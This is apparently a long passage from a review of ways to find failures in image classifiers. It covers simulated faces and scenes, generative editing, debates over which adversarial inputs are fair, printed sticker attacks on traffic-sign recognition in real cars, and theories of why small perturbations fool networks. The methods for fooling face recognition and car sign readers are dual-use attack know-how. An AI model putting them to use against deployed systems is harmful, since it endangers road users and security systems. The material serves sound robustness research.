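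The search keeps a bell curve for each parameter, with a fixed variance of 0.05 and a centre μ that moves. At each iteration it draws K lists of parameters from these curves, renders them and computes the losses L₁ to L_K. It stops if one is above the threshold for an error. Otherwise it moves the centre:

μ ← μ + η × the average over k of [(L_k − β)(ρ_k − μ)/σ²].

Here η sets the size of the step, β is a baseline such as the average loss, and σ² is the variance. The rule moves the centre towards draws with a higher loss than the baseline and away from draws with a lower loss. It is called REINFORCE and comes from reinforcement learning, where a random rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Over many draws, the average in the formula equals the slope of the expected loss with respect to μ, and computing it does not require differentiating the simulator.

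For example, if a parameter's centre is at 0 and draws of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 give losses of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the average loss is 0.6. The differences from that average are −0.2, −0.1, 0 and 0.3. Multiplying each difference by its draw gives 0.04, 0.01, 0 and 0.09, which average 0.035. Dividing by 0.05 gives 0.7, so with η = 0.1 the centre moves to 0.07, towards the draws with higher losses.

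In the first experiment, Ruiz and colleagues varied 15 shape and 15 texture parameters. The network had an accuracy of 99.1% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set of real photographs, and 99% on 100 random simulated faces. After 100 searches of up to 200 iterations each, its accuracy on the resulting faces was 36%. In other words, 64 of the searches found a face that the network failed to match with itself. (This counts successful searches, so it isn't an estimate of how often the network would fail in use.)

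The second experiment varied 30 shape parameters, 30 texture parameters and two head angles. It tested four networks, each between 98.85% and 99.1% accurate on the real photographs. The table gives their accuracy on the simulated faces that each method produced. Random optimisation is a simpler search that takes random steps.

| Network | Uniform sampling | Gaussian sampling | Random optimisation | Learned search |
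|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace CBAM-ResNet50 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 93% | 49% |
| CosFace CBAM-ResNet50 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 86% | 57% |
| ArcFace SE-CBAM-ResNet50 | 99.8% | 97.7% | 73% | 34% |
| ArcFace MobileNet | 100% | 99.8% | 96% | 58% |

The failing faces shared some features, such as long noses, tucked-in jaws, very pale or very dark skin, and differences between the left and right sides. One shape parameter tucks in the jaw, a change that is hard to notice from the front but obvious from the side, so the two views are harder to match.

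### How much the learned search saves

Against the first network in the table, the 100 learned searches found 51 failures in 12,587 iterations, or about 4.1 per 1,000. Uniform sampling found one in 1,000 tries. The learned search was therefore about four times as efficient, but that ratio is uncertain because it depends on a single random hit. The 95% confidence interval for the uniform sampling rate runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 1,000, so the learned search could be 160 times as efficient or slightly less efficient. An iteration may also involve several renders, since K can be more than one, in which case the search would need more computation than the iteration count suggests.

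Gaussian sampling did better than uniform sampling, finding seven failures in 1,000 tries on the same network, a higher rate than the learned search achieved. At that rate, 200 tries would produce at least one failure about 75% of the time, while the learned search succeeded in 51% of its runs. By the same calculation, Gaussian sampling does better on three of the four networks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Gaussian sampling probably produced more extreme faces. Its bell curves were so wide that, if they were centred on the average face, about a third of the values would fall at or beyond the limits of the range. Still, the experiment is much better evidence that a classifier that scores 99% can still fail than that a learned search is the most efficient way to find the failures.

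The learned search used most of its iterations on runs that failed. The 49 unsuccessful runs would each have used all 200 of their iterations, or 9,800 of the total, which leaves an average of about 55 for each successful run. Ruiz and colleagues report that most unsuccessful runs got stuck at the limits of the parameter ranges, especially when there were many parameters. Restarting stuck runs from different parameter values might avoid many of these wasted iterations.

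### Recovering a known weakness

Ruiz and colleagues also tested whether simulated faces could reveal a weakness that the researchers had created on purpose. They trained one network on about 491,000 real photographs. For a second network they removed the photographs of faces turned far to one side, which left about 440,000, and for a third they removed those turned far to the other side, which left about 449,000. They then showed all three networks 25 simulated people, each with one picture from the front and another with the face turned by varying amounts.

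The second and third networks each did worst, relative to the normal network, on the side missing from their training photographs. At full profile on the side missing for the second network, its similarity scores were 0.18 lower than the normal network's, while the third network's were only 0.01 lower. On the other side, the third network's scores were 0.16 lower. The second network's were also 0.10 lower there, even though its training photographs had included that side.

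This test varied one parameter, and the researchers knew in advance which one to vary. It is good evidence that FLAME can reveal a large gap in training data on head angle, but much weaker evidence that the strange faces found with 62 parameters match faces that would fool the network in a photograph. Ruiz and colleagues call verifying this kind of match the most challenging part of this research.

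### From one failure to a region

To find out how much a failing face could change and still fail, Ruiz and colleagues looked for the whole adversarial region around it, using the method behind the "fill" tool in a paint program. They start at the failing parameters and lay a grid around them. Each point on the grid has two neighbours for every parameter, one higher and one lower. The method tests the neighbours of the first point, adds any failures to the region, then tests the neighbours of those failures, and continues until there are no new points to test.

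The researchers tested a grid of values for one shape parameter and one texture parameter, on a front view with a neutral expression and a side view with an open jaw. One network had a connected region of failures. The others had none in this setting, although all had been trained on the same photographs. This shows that failures can form regions, but only for one network and two parameters. The grid also cannot establish whether the network fails on faces between the tested points.

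The method quickly becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. A block of three values per parameter has nine points with two parameters, but 3⁶², or about 4 × 10²⁹, with 62.

Hamdi and colleagues tried to describe the failures without a grid by training a network to produce failing scenes. They rendered 20,000 random scenes for each of 12 kinds of object and ran the detector YOLOv3 on them. For each kind, they kept the 100 scenes where YOLOv3's confidence in the correct label was lowest, and trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the parameters of those scenes. In a GAN, a discriminator learns to distinguish a generator's examples from the originals, while the generator learns to make them harder to distinguish. The trained generator, which they call BBGAN, outputs new lists of parameters that resemble those of the failing scenes.

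BBGAN generated 250 new scenes for each kind of object, and a scene counted as a failure when the detector's confidence in the correct label was 0.3 or less. On average, 74.5% of BBGAN's scenes failed, compared with 45.7% for random sampling and 47.0% for a single bell curve fitted to the same 100 scenes. Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the scores and uses it to choose the next scene, reached 56.1%. Adding BBGAN's own scenes to the original pool, selecting the worst again and retraining raised its failure rate to 80.5%.

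The failure rate was 37.1% in the original pool of random scenes and 45.7% in the later random scenes. With this many images, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so small differences between methods may not mean much, but BBGAN's lead is too large to dismiss this way.

The generator is less useful when there are few parameters. In a driving task with three parameters (the camera's height, its tilt and the weather), standard statistical models trained on all the random results found failures 96% to 100% of the time. Driving tests are also slow, because the car's actions change what it sees next, so the simulator has to run a whole drive. One drive took 15 minutes, so the 1,000 drives needed before training would take about 250 hours on a single machine.

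A high failure rate doesn't show that the generator covers all the ways a detector can fail. A generator that returned the same failing scene 250 times would score 100%. Hamdi and colleagues checked that their scenes varied, but they trained BBGAN on only the worst 100 scenes in each pool, or 0.5%, although more than a third of the pool counted as failures. BBGAN could therefore easily miss the milder failures.

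### Image generators as simulators

A 3D scene contains only what someone has modelled. A learned image generator is a neural network trained on many pictures, so it can produce new ones without a 3D model of each object, and a tester can compute gradients through it.

*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) used a face-editing generator with named parameters, such as "eyeglasses", "age" and "nose shape", and followed the gradient to adjust them until a classifier got the person's gender wrong. Changing age alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to 35%, and changing three attributes together reduced it to between 1% and 3%. Picking the worst of ten random settings left accuracy at 81% or more in the same tests. With a different generator and five attributes, however, the random method did better, reducing accuracy to 32.8%, compared with 70.4% for the gradient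 search.

The names of the attributes can also be misleading. Turning a head by ten degrees in a 3D scene changes only the angle, but a generator learns "age" from photographs in which older people also tend to have greyer hair, so changing one may change the other. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that such attributes can't be perfectly separated.

A gradient search can also drive a generator into producing nonsense, which the classifier then mislabels. *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation* (Shetty, Fritz and Schiele, 2020) describes a way to limit this. The method edits one object in a real photograph, changing its appearance but keeping its outline. A cow's new appearance, for example, must be a weighted mixture of the appearances of real cows. The gradient can change only the weights, which must be positive and add up to one.

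Ten steps of this search lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 81.2 to 62.4. People still accepted the original label for 93% of the edited objects, compared with 99% of unedited ones, though they found the edited objects less typical. Letting the search also move the object lowered mAP to 59.5. These few visible changes did about as much damage as an L∞ attack restricted to the same object, which lowered mAP to 58.7 by invisibly changing thousands of pixel values, each by at most 8/255.

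### What latent vectors lose

Most image generators don't have named attributes. They turn a latent vector, which is a list of numbers, into a picture. A small GAN may take 100 numbers, while the version of Stable Diffusion used in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) takes 16,384. This diffusion model also takes a text prompt, which the researchers used to specify the object they wanted.

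They searched these vectors with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. It starts with 25 slightly altered copies of one vector and generates a picture from each. It then keeps the ten vectors whose pictures have the smallest gap between the probability of the intended label and the probability of the most likely wrong label. It makes new vectors by joining parts of two of these and adding random noise. If a round brings no improvement, it doubles the noise. The search stops at the first picture the classifier mislabels, or after 250 rounds.

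The researchers asked 364 people to judge the pictures that the classifiers got wrong, two people per picture. The table shows what remained after their judgements, for the smaller of two starting noise levels.

| Pictures and generator | Searches | Classifier gave another label | People agreed it was a valid picture | Intended label was still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, diffusion model | 87 | 44 | 20 | 6 |
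| CIFAR-10, GAN | 69 | 46 | 21 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, diffusion model | 87 | 78 | 47 | 29 |
| Teddy bears, diffusion model | 87 | 86 | 79 | 39 |
| Pizzas, diffusion model | 73 | 71 | 70 | 65 |

For pizzas, 65 of the 71 apparent failures were real, but for digits only 6 of 44 were. In many of the other digit cases, the search had changed the picture until it showed a different digit or no digit at all, so the classifier may have been right to change its answer. Someone therefore has to look at every picture. A 3D simulator avoids most of this problem because the tester knows what is in the scene.

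The tester also loses the explanation that a 3D scene provides. A developer can act on "the bus was tilted 40 degrees" but usually not on a change to the 5,000th number in a latent vector. Diffusion models are slow, too. They take about 1.9 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10, so a search that used all 250 rounds would take more than three hours. Maryam and colleagues trained or adjusted each generator on the classifier's training data, so situations missing from that data may also be missing from the tests.

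Later methods try to keep the search closer to recognisable pictures. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, by Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), compares two ways of restricting a GAN's latent vectors. Mixing the vectors of two pictures, with a binary search for the point where the label changes, exposed more errors and produced more valid and more varied pictures than random sampling from a restricted range. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) starts from a real picture and moves its latent vector towards examples of other classes. In tests on five datasets and ten classifiers, this found more errors than comparable methods, and many of the new pictures stayed close to the original by an automatic measure. Moving towards another class reaches a classifier's boundary efficiently, but moving too far changes the correct label.

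Diffusion models can also start from a real photograph. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes an early method of this kind called DiffAttack. It runs the model's noise-removing steps backwards to find a latent vector that reproduces the photograph, then changes that vector using the gradient of the classifier's loss, computed through the noise-removing steps. An extra term in the loss preserves the structure of the original picture.

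*RenderBender* (2024), a survey of attacks that use differentiable rendering, describes a method called ViewFool that trains a neural radiance field (NeRF) on 100 images of an object. A NeRF is a network that can draw the object from new viewpoints. The tester then searches over viewpoints, so the camera angle of each failure is known, as it would be in an ordinary 3D scene.

### Editing pictures with words

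Changes made by image editors that follow written instructions are easier to interpret than changes to a latent vector, because the instruction describes the change, such as a wet road or a red car. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) uses such editors to test models that answer questions about pictures. When a model cites a feature to explain its answer, the test changes that feature and checks whether the model's behaviour is consistent with its explanation. The paper reports that recent editors, such as FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit, alter less of the surrounding picture than earlier GAN-based tools. Written instructions still have no units, so "slightly foggier" doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of fog.

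*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) automates the whole loop with plausible edits that become progressively harder. The performance of several leading models fell sharply, and the models shared weaknesses that a tester could exploit to lower it further. This kind of search is therefore still useful for testing better models. An automatic detector judges what the edited pictures show, and its precision was 84% when compared with people. About one in six of its positive judgements was wrong, so some reported failures may not be real.

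Editing can also leave traces that affect the model's answer. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) controls for this with matched edits. The researchers erase a lesion from a medical image and ask a model whether the lesion is there. They also make a comparable control edit that leaves the lesion in place. If the model stops reporting the lesion after the control edit, the editing tool probably caused the change.

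In one test, Stable Diffusion erased the lesions, and the model correctly found none in 74% of the edited images. After the control edits, it missed 7 of the 162 lesions (about 4%) that it had found in the original images. The tool's traces therefore explain only a small part of the change in the model's answers. The researchers repeated the test with several editing tools, some of which they had kept out of the model's training, because a model can learn to recognise the marks of a tool it was trained on.

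## Which test inputs count as fair?

A misclassified test image is a real failure only if the tester's label for it is correct. Most of the apparent failures that Maryam and colleagues found with handwritten digits didn't meet this condition. A real failure matters in practice only if someone or something could put such an image in front of the classifier. Researchers have argued about this second condition mostly in terms of attackers.

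### What would an attacker do?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sorted attackers by which inputs they are free to submit.

| Type of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, changed so little that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate crops a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
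| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A banned visitor wears a disguise to get past a face-recognition camera and human guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | A spammer designs an image from scratch around an advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

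The pixel-level test is closest to the first row. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers used its rules, often citing security as the reason. They then looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no compelling case. A subtle change can help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't make one will use an obvious one. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture openly, because the viewers don't mind.

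The usual example in these papers is a stop sign with tiny alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Both attacks are easier, require no knowledge of machine learning and work on every classifier. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

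An attacker can even submit unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and defences that lower clean accuracy make it easier. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench's L∞ list misclassifies 6.4% of unmodified images, so this attack would take about 16 tries on average. Against the best ordinary model, which misclassifies 0.5%, it would take about 200.

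Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3. Their attack could change background pixels by any amount, but not the digit or its immediate surroundings. People could still read the digits easily, but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It needed no access to the classifier's internals and typically found an error within six tries.

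### Why test tiny changes anyway?

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote that critique, had helped start the research it criticised. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) agrees that searching within a norm budget is a "toy game" and doesn't describe real attacks. He values it because images within a small budget should keep their label, so testers can avoid the slow, expensive work of having people label every attacked image. On this view, the budget should be as large as possible without changing the correct label, whether or not people can see the change.

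Goodfellow had hoped that some simple idea would solve the toy game and also make classifiers robust to changes that are harder to test. But by 2018 the best defences were the ones trained directly on the game, and they were robust only within its perturbation budget. He called this outcome disappointing.

Another argument for the test comes from Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019). In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, they think a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, though they accept that withstanding tiny changes doesn't imply withstanding realistic attacks. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, similarly treat robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement where security matters.

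This argument is strongest when the attacker controls the image file, as a spammer does. Someone who can only put a sticker on a sign cannot adjust every pixel that a car's camera records. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the norm-bounded attacker has unrealistically fine control over pixels and unrealistically little freedom to make large changes.

Developers have to decide how much clean accuracy to give up. Goodfellow suggests estimating what share of inputs will come from attackers and choosing the model that does best on that mix of clean and attacked inputs. In his example, an ImageNet defence called adversarial logit pairing beats an undefended model only if at least 7.1% of inputs are attacks. The defence therefore gains about 13 percentage points of accuracy under attack for each point of clean accuracy it loses (0.929 / 0.071). The 7.1% threshold would rise if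 someone found a stronger attack on the defended model.

### Attackers and bad luck

Some testers aren't worried about attackers. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) notes that someone might study how a self-driving car behaves in the worst case without believing that anyone would try to make it crash.

To show why random testing isn't enough, Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching it, whereas a deliberate search might find the failure quickly. One in a billion is also less rare than it sounds. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would take about a billion pictures daily. (Successive pictures are similar, so the failures would come in clusters.)

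But a search that finds a failure doesn't show how often that failure would happen by chance. In the linear cat-and-dog classifier described earlier, a tiny change in a chosen direction changed the label, while much larger random changes hardly ever did. An attacker with access to the image file could exploit that weakness, but sensor noise would almost never trigger it. By contrast, no attacker controls low sun, but anyone driving west in the evening may run into it.

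So a tester concerned with attackers should ask what resources an attack requires and what the attacker gains, while a tester concerned with accidents needs to know how often the conditions occur. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful attacker can't make a system fail, chance is very unlikely to do so either. That's right for the inputs the attacker was allowed to try, but a search within 8/255 of a clear photograph doesn't include the same road in fog.

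### When the picture changes its meaning

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested Goodfellow's assumption that images within the budget keep their label. They reversed the usual attack by looking for small changes that alter what a person sees but not the classifier's answer. They call these invariance attacks.

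Their program took a handwritten digit, found the image of a different digit that matched it most closely after small shifts and rotations, and changed the original to resemble that image as closely as the perturbation limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a digit other than the original.

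| L∞ budget | Label changed, automated attack | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One of the tested classifiers had certificates for at least 87% of test images at a budget of 0.4. On the automated attack's images at that budget, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human raters on only 63%. On the handmade images, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that every image within 0.4 of a 3 is still a 3.

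An image within the perturbation budget does not always keep the original's label. Goodfellow's lecture includes a 4 and a 9 that differ by at most 0.76 at any pixel. The image halfway between them is within 0.38 of both, so under a budget of 0.4 it would have to be labeled both a 4 and a 9.

Training against pixel-level attacks made this problem worse. On the images whose label had changed at a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at the same budget never did. That comparison used a few dozen images at most, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same trend when they trained networks with increasing budgets.

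A budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual 8/255, and digits are unusually simple pictures. The problem still occurs at 8/255, where Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid CIFAR-10 images. For 39% of those images, most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the classifier. The images came from attacks on a very robust model, whereas an ordinary model usually fails at perturbations far too small to change what the picture shows.

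A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one is probably out of reach. A perfect measure would always put images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier, since anyone who had it could classify any new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known one. Mangal and colleagues considered using a second neural network to judge whether two images mean the same thing, but an attacker could fool both networks at once.

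Semantic tests can also produce unfair inputs, though in other ways. A 3D simulator can put a bus behind a lorry, or so far away that it covers four pixels. The simulator's record of the scene still correctly includes the bus, but nobody could be expected to see it. An image editor keeps no such record, so someone has to check its pictures.

### How accurate are the checks?

Most studies pay people to label the images. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), three crowd workers labelled each of 4,800 altered pictures, mostly of scenes such as rooms and buildings. The majority chose the intended label for 99.7% of the pictures altered by fine noise and 98.7% of those altered in style. A majority vote can hide disagreement, though. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) used five workers per picture, and all five agreed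 on only about half of the pictures. By comparison, in the digit study by Tramèr and colleagues, all the raters agreed on 98 of 100 unmodified digits.

Raters also mislabel ordinary images, so a study needs to test them on unmodified images too. Bartoldson and colleagues did this and found that accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. They counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. If all four guessed at random among the ten labels, at least two would be right about 5% of the time, so the rule lets through a few images that nobody recognised.

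GPT-4, one of the four raters, labelled 44% of the attacked images correctly, compared with an average of about 64% for the three people. Current models would probably do better, but any model used as the judge may share the weaknesses of the classifier under test.

Automatic validators are programs that filter out invalid images. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) compares their decisions with those of human assessors. A validator can accept an image that people reject, or reject one that people accept. The first error matters especially because searches produce so many invalid images. If a search returns 1,000 apparent failures, of which 200 are valid, a validator that is right 90% of the time on both valid and invalid images keeps 180 valid images and 80 invalid ones. Nearly a third of the failures it approves are therefore false.

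### The range decides the result

After settling the label, the tester has to decide which scenes are plausible enough to include. The simplest way is to set a range for each parameter, and the choice of ranges can determine the test result.

Suppose a classifier recognises a bus tilted by up to 30 degrees either way and fails beyond that. A tester who allows tilts of up to 20 degrees finds no failures, while one who samples evenly from the full circle finds that the classifier fails 83% of the time. Both results are accurate, but neither means much without the range of tilts tested. The same is true of Alcorn and colleagues' finding that a classifier mislabelled about 97% of random poses, many of which a vehicle on the road would never take.

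The results of pixel-level tests also depend on which inputs count as fair. Talluri tested ten RobustBench models under several norms instead of L∞ alone. Counting the worst result across the norms lowered the models' robust accuracy by an average of 23.5 percentage points. Attacks measured by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, consistently did the most damage to models trained against L∞ attacks.

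Separate ranges also allow impossible combinations. A midday sun and a starry sky may each be within range, but they shouldn't appear together. One solution is to give every scene a probability and have the search favour likely ones. *From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for the starting positions in a driving simulation. One map has 372 places to put a vehicle, which gives about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ ways to place the tested car and five others.

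Their search combines two quantities. The prior is the probability of a starting arrangement, and the likelihood is the probability that the arrangement leads to a failure. The search looks for arrangements where the product is high:

score = prior × likelihood.

For example, an arrangement with a prior of 0.001 and a 90% chance of failure scores 0.0009. One with a prior of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure scores 0.005, so it ranks higher even though it is much less likely to fail on any one run. A neural network estimates the chance of failure. It is trained on near misses as well as collisions, because collisions alone are too rare to learn from. The method moves many arrangements towards higher scores at once, while pushing them apart so that they don't all end up at the same failure. Compared with existing methods, it raised the rate of safety violations by up to 27.68%.

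The weak point of any such method is the prior. If a tester estimates it from ordinary driving records, a situation that never appears in them gets a probability close to zero, and the search avoids it, even though rare situations are the main reason to run a search. A hard limit on the range has the same drawback, though an outsider can easily see what the tester left out.

Some studies ask people whether the images look real. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for such studies, proposes that an altered image should look as though it came from the same source as the originals, which is easier to test than whether it looks "natural". These studies also have to account for flaws in the image generator. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, people judged 74.7% of the generator's unaltered pictures to be real, compared with 74.3% of those altered by noise and 70.8% of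 those altered in style. The generator therefore accounted for most of the pictures that people didn't judge real, and the attack added less than four percentage points.

*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) asked workers to pick the generated image out of ten. If the fake were perfect, workers would miss it 90% of the time by chance, so a 50% miss rate would be a poor result for the generated images.

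However, these tests check whether an input looks real, which is different from whether it is likely. A photorealistic elephant on a motorway would pass all of them, while a crudely drawn pedestrian at dusk would fail them, even though pedestrians are out at dusk every day.

### Printed patches and altered signs

Stickers and altered road signs fall between the two kinds of test. The attacker computes a pattern much as in a pixel-level test, but then prints it and attaches it to an object. The pattern covers a limited area and can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes. It has to work from different distances and angles and in different light.

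Early results suggested that this was fairly easy. In *Rogue Signs* (2018), researchers drove towards printed signs at about 10 miles per hour, starting from 80 feet away, with a camera behind the windscreen. Their sign-recognition program gave the attacker's chosen label to 95.74% of the frames in which it detected an altered traffic sign. For an altered logo, the figure was 56.60%. Each approach took about five and a half seconds, and the researchers analysed every fifth frame, so each pass gave only about 33 frames. They also tested their own program rather than a car's. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's system in real driving.

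Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran a broader test on four recent car models from popular brands. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the software. Carmakers keep their software secret, so the researchers designed the stickers against two public models and hoped they would also work on the cars. They drove towards stop signs and 25 mph signs at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, three times for each combination of car, sign, attack and public model.

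The stickers failed in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, they hid a stop sign from the same car on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when those attacks were transferred to unfamiliar models.

Wang and colleagues think memory is one major reason. They showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still responded as if the sign were there. A sticker that hides a sign from such a car has to work every time the car might recognise the sign, while a fake sign has to work only once. If a car has five independent chances to read a sign and each attack succeeds half the time on each chance, the sticker hides the sign about 3% of the time (0.5⁵) and the fake sign fools the car about 97% of the time. When Wang and colleagues rescored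 earlier hiding attacks to allow for memory, some success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for attackers with full access to the model.

However, memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks and the car that the stickers fooled had it. A simpler explanation for many of the failed attacks is that stickers designed against public models often don't work on the cars' own software.

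The test also doesn't show that stickers are harmless at normal speeds. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour but less than four at 30, which gives it far fewer chances to recognise the sign. All the drives took place on sunny afternoons, and an attack that failed in all three of its runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63%. It's fair to conclude that published attacks don't work reliably on cars in general, but that one may happen to work on a particular model. Newer attacks keep appearing. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) puts the pattern around the edge of the sign, away from the numbers and arrows that drivers look at, and tests printed versions from several distances and angles.

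### What has failed on real roads

The best-known official cases in the United States involve ordinary conditions. In October 2024 the road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software after four crashes in poor visibility from causes such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One killed a pedestrian. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 robotaxis because their software could let them drive into chains, gates and similar barriers.

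A semantic test could include all of these conditions, since glare, fog, dust and the thickness of a chain are natural scene parameters, but a pixel-level test around a clear photograph would include none of them. Crash records are a good reason to put such conditions in the test range first, but they aren't evidence that attacks never happen, because they leave out most errors that end harmlessly. If a sticker made a car miss a stop sign at an empty junction, the error would probably never appear in them. The records also don't always distinguish a failure to detect an object from a bad decision about one the software had detected.

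## What does each test show about why a classifier fails?

To fix a misclassification, a developer needs to know what caused it. A pixel-level test gives the developer a list of tiny changes to pixel values, and researchers have argued for more than ten years about what such a list means. A semantic test gives a description such as "the bus was upside down", which can also be misleading, though it sounds much more useful.

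### Small perturbations and ordinary noise

Local linearity is the oldest explanation still in use. Over short distances, a network behaves roughly like a linear classifier, so thousands of tiny changes can all push the score the same way, as in the cat-and-dog example. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this idea to predict how far away the nearest error should be.

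Take a correctly classified image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Suppose the classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the L2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomised smoothing. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away.

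The number of pixels doesn't appear in this formula, but it affects how far the noisy copies are from the original image. For an image with n values, that distance is about σ√n. With σ = 0.1, it is 0.17 for three values and 5.54 for a 32 by 32 colour image. If noise of size 5.54 causes an error 1% of the time, there should be another error more than 20 times closer to the original. This is because the noisy copies lie near the surface of a sphere around the image, and in thousands of dimensions almost all of that surface is close to the equator. A flat boundary that cuts off even 1% of the surface therefore has to pass near the centre, where the original image is.

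Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most distances to these errors were close to the prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted. So the small perturbations that fool a network don't need a special explanation, given how often it fails on noisy images.

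The prediction can still be far off for a single image. With noise added, one photograph of a panda was labeled "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which predicts that the nearest error is at a distance of about 0.25. An attack aimed at that label found an error at 0.19, but an attack that could aim at any wrong label found one at 0.024. The digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained is another exception, since it resists small perturbations but does no better on noisy images.

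The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result without assuming a flat boundary. For any classifier, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, μ is the error rate in that noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Raising that distance from 0.23 to 0.5 at σ = 0.1 would require cutting the error rate in noise from 1% to about 3 in 10 million. The theorem covers only noisy images, so it doesn't prove that clean photographs have errors nearby.

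The connection also provides an easy way to check defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that later attacks had broken, and none had improved accuracy in noise. The test uses random sampling, so it doesn't depend on finding a strong attack.

Local linearity explains why a misclassified input should lie close to a correctly classified one, but not why training makes a network respond to the particular direction that causes the error, or why a perturbation that fools one network often fools another.

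### Patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the directions contain real information. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1:

- A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero.
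- A useful feature is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker has changed every image, within the budget, to make y × f(x) as low as possible.

A non-robust feature is useful for classification, but a small change to the image can make it misleading. For example, a faint texture might be slightly more common in pictures of cats than of dogs. Training rewards a network for using the texture because it improves accuracy, but an attacker can add or remove it without anyone noticing.

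To test whether such features exist, they ran this experiment:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, pick a label at random and attack the image, within a small budget, until the network gives it that label.
3. Save the attacked image with the new label. A picture of a dog that the network now calls a cat goes into the new training set as "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on unmodified test images with their correct labels.

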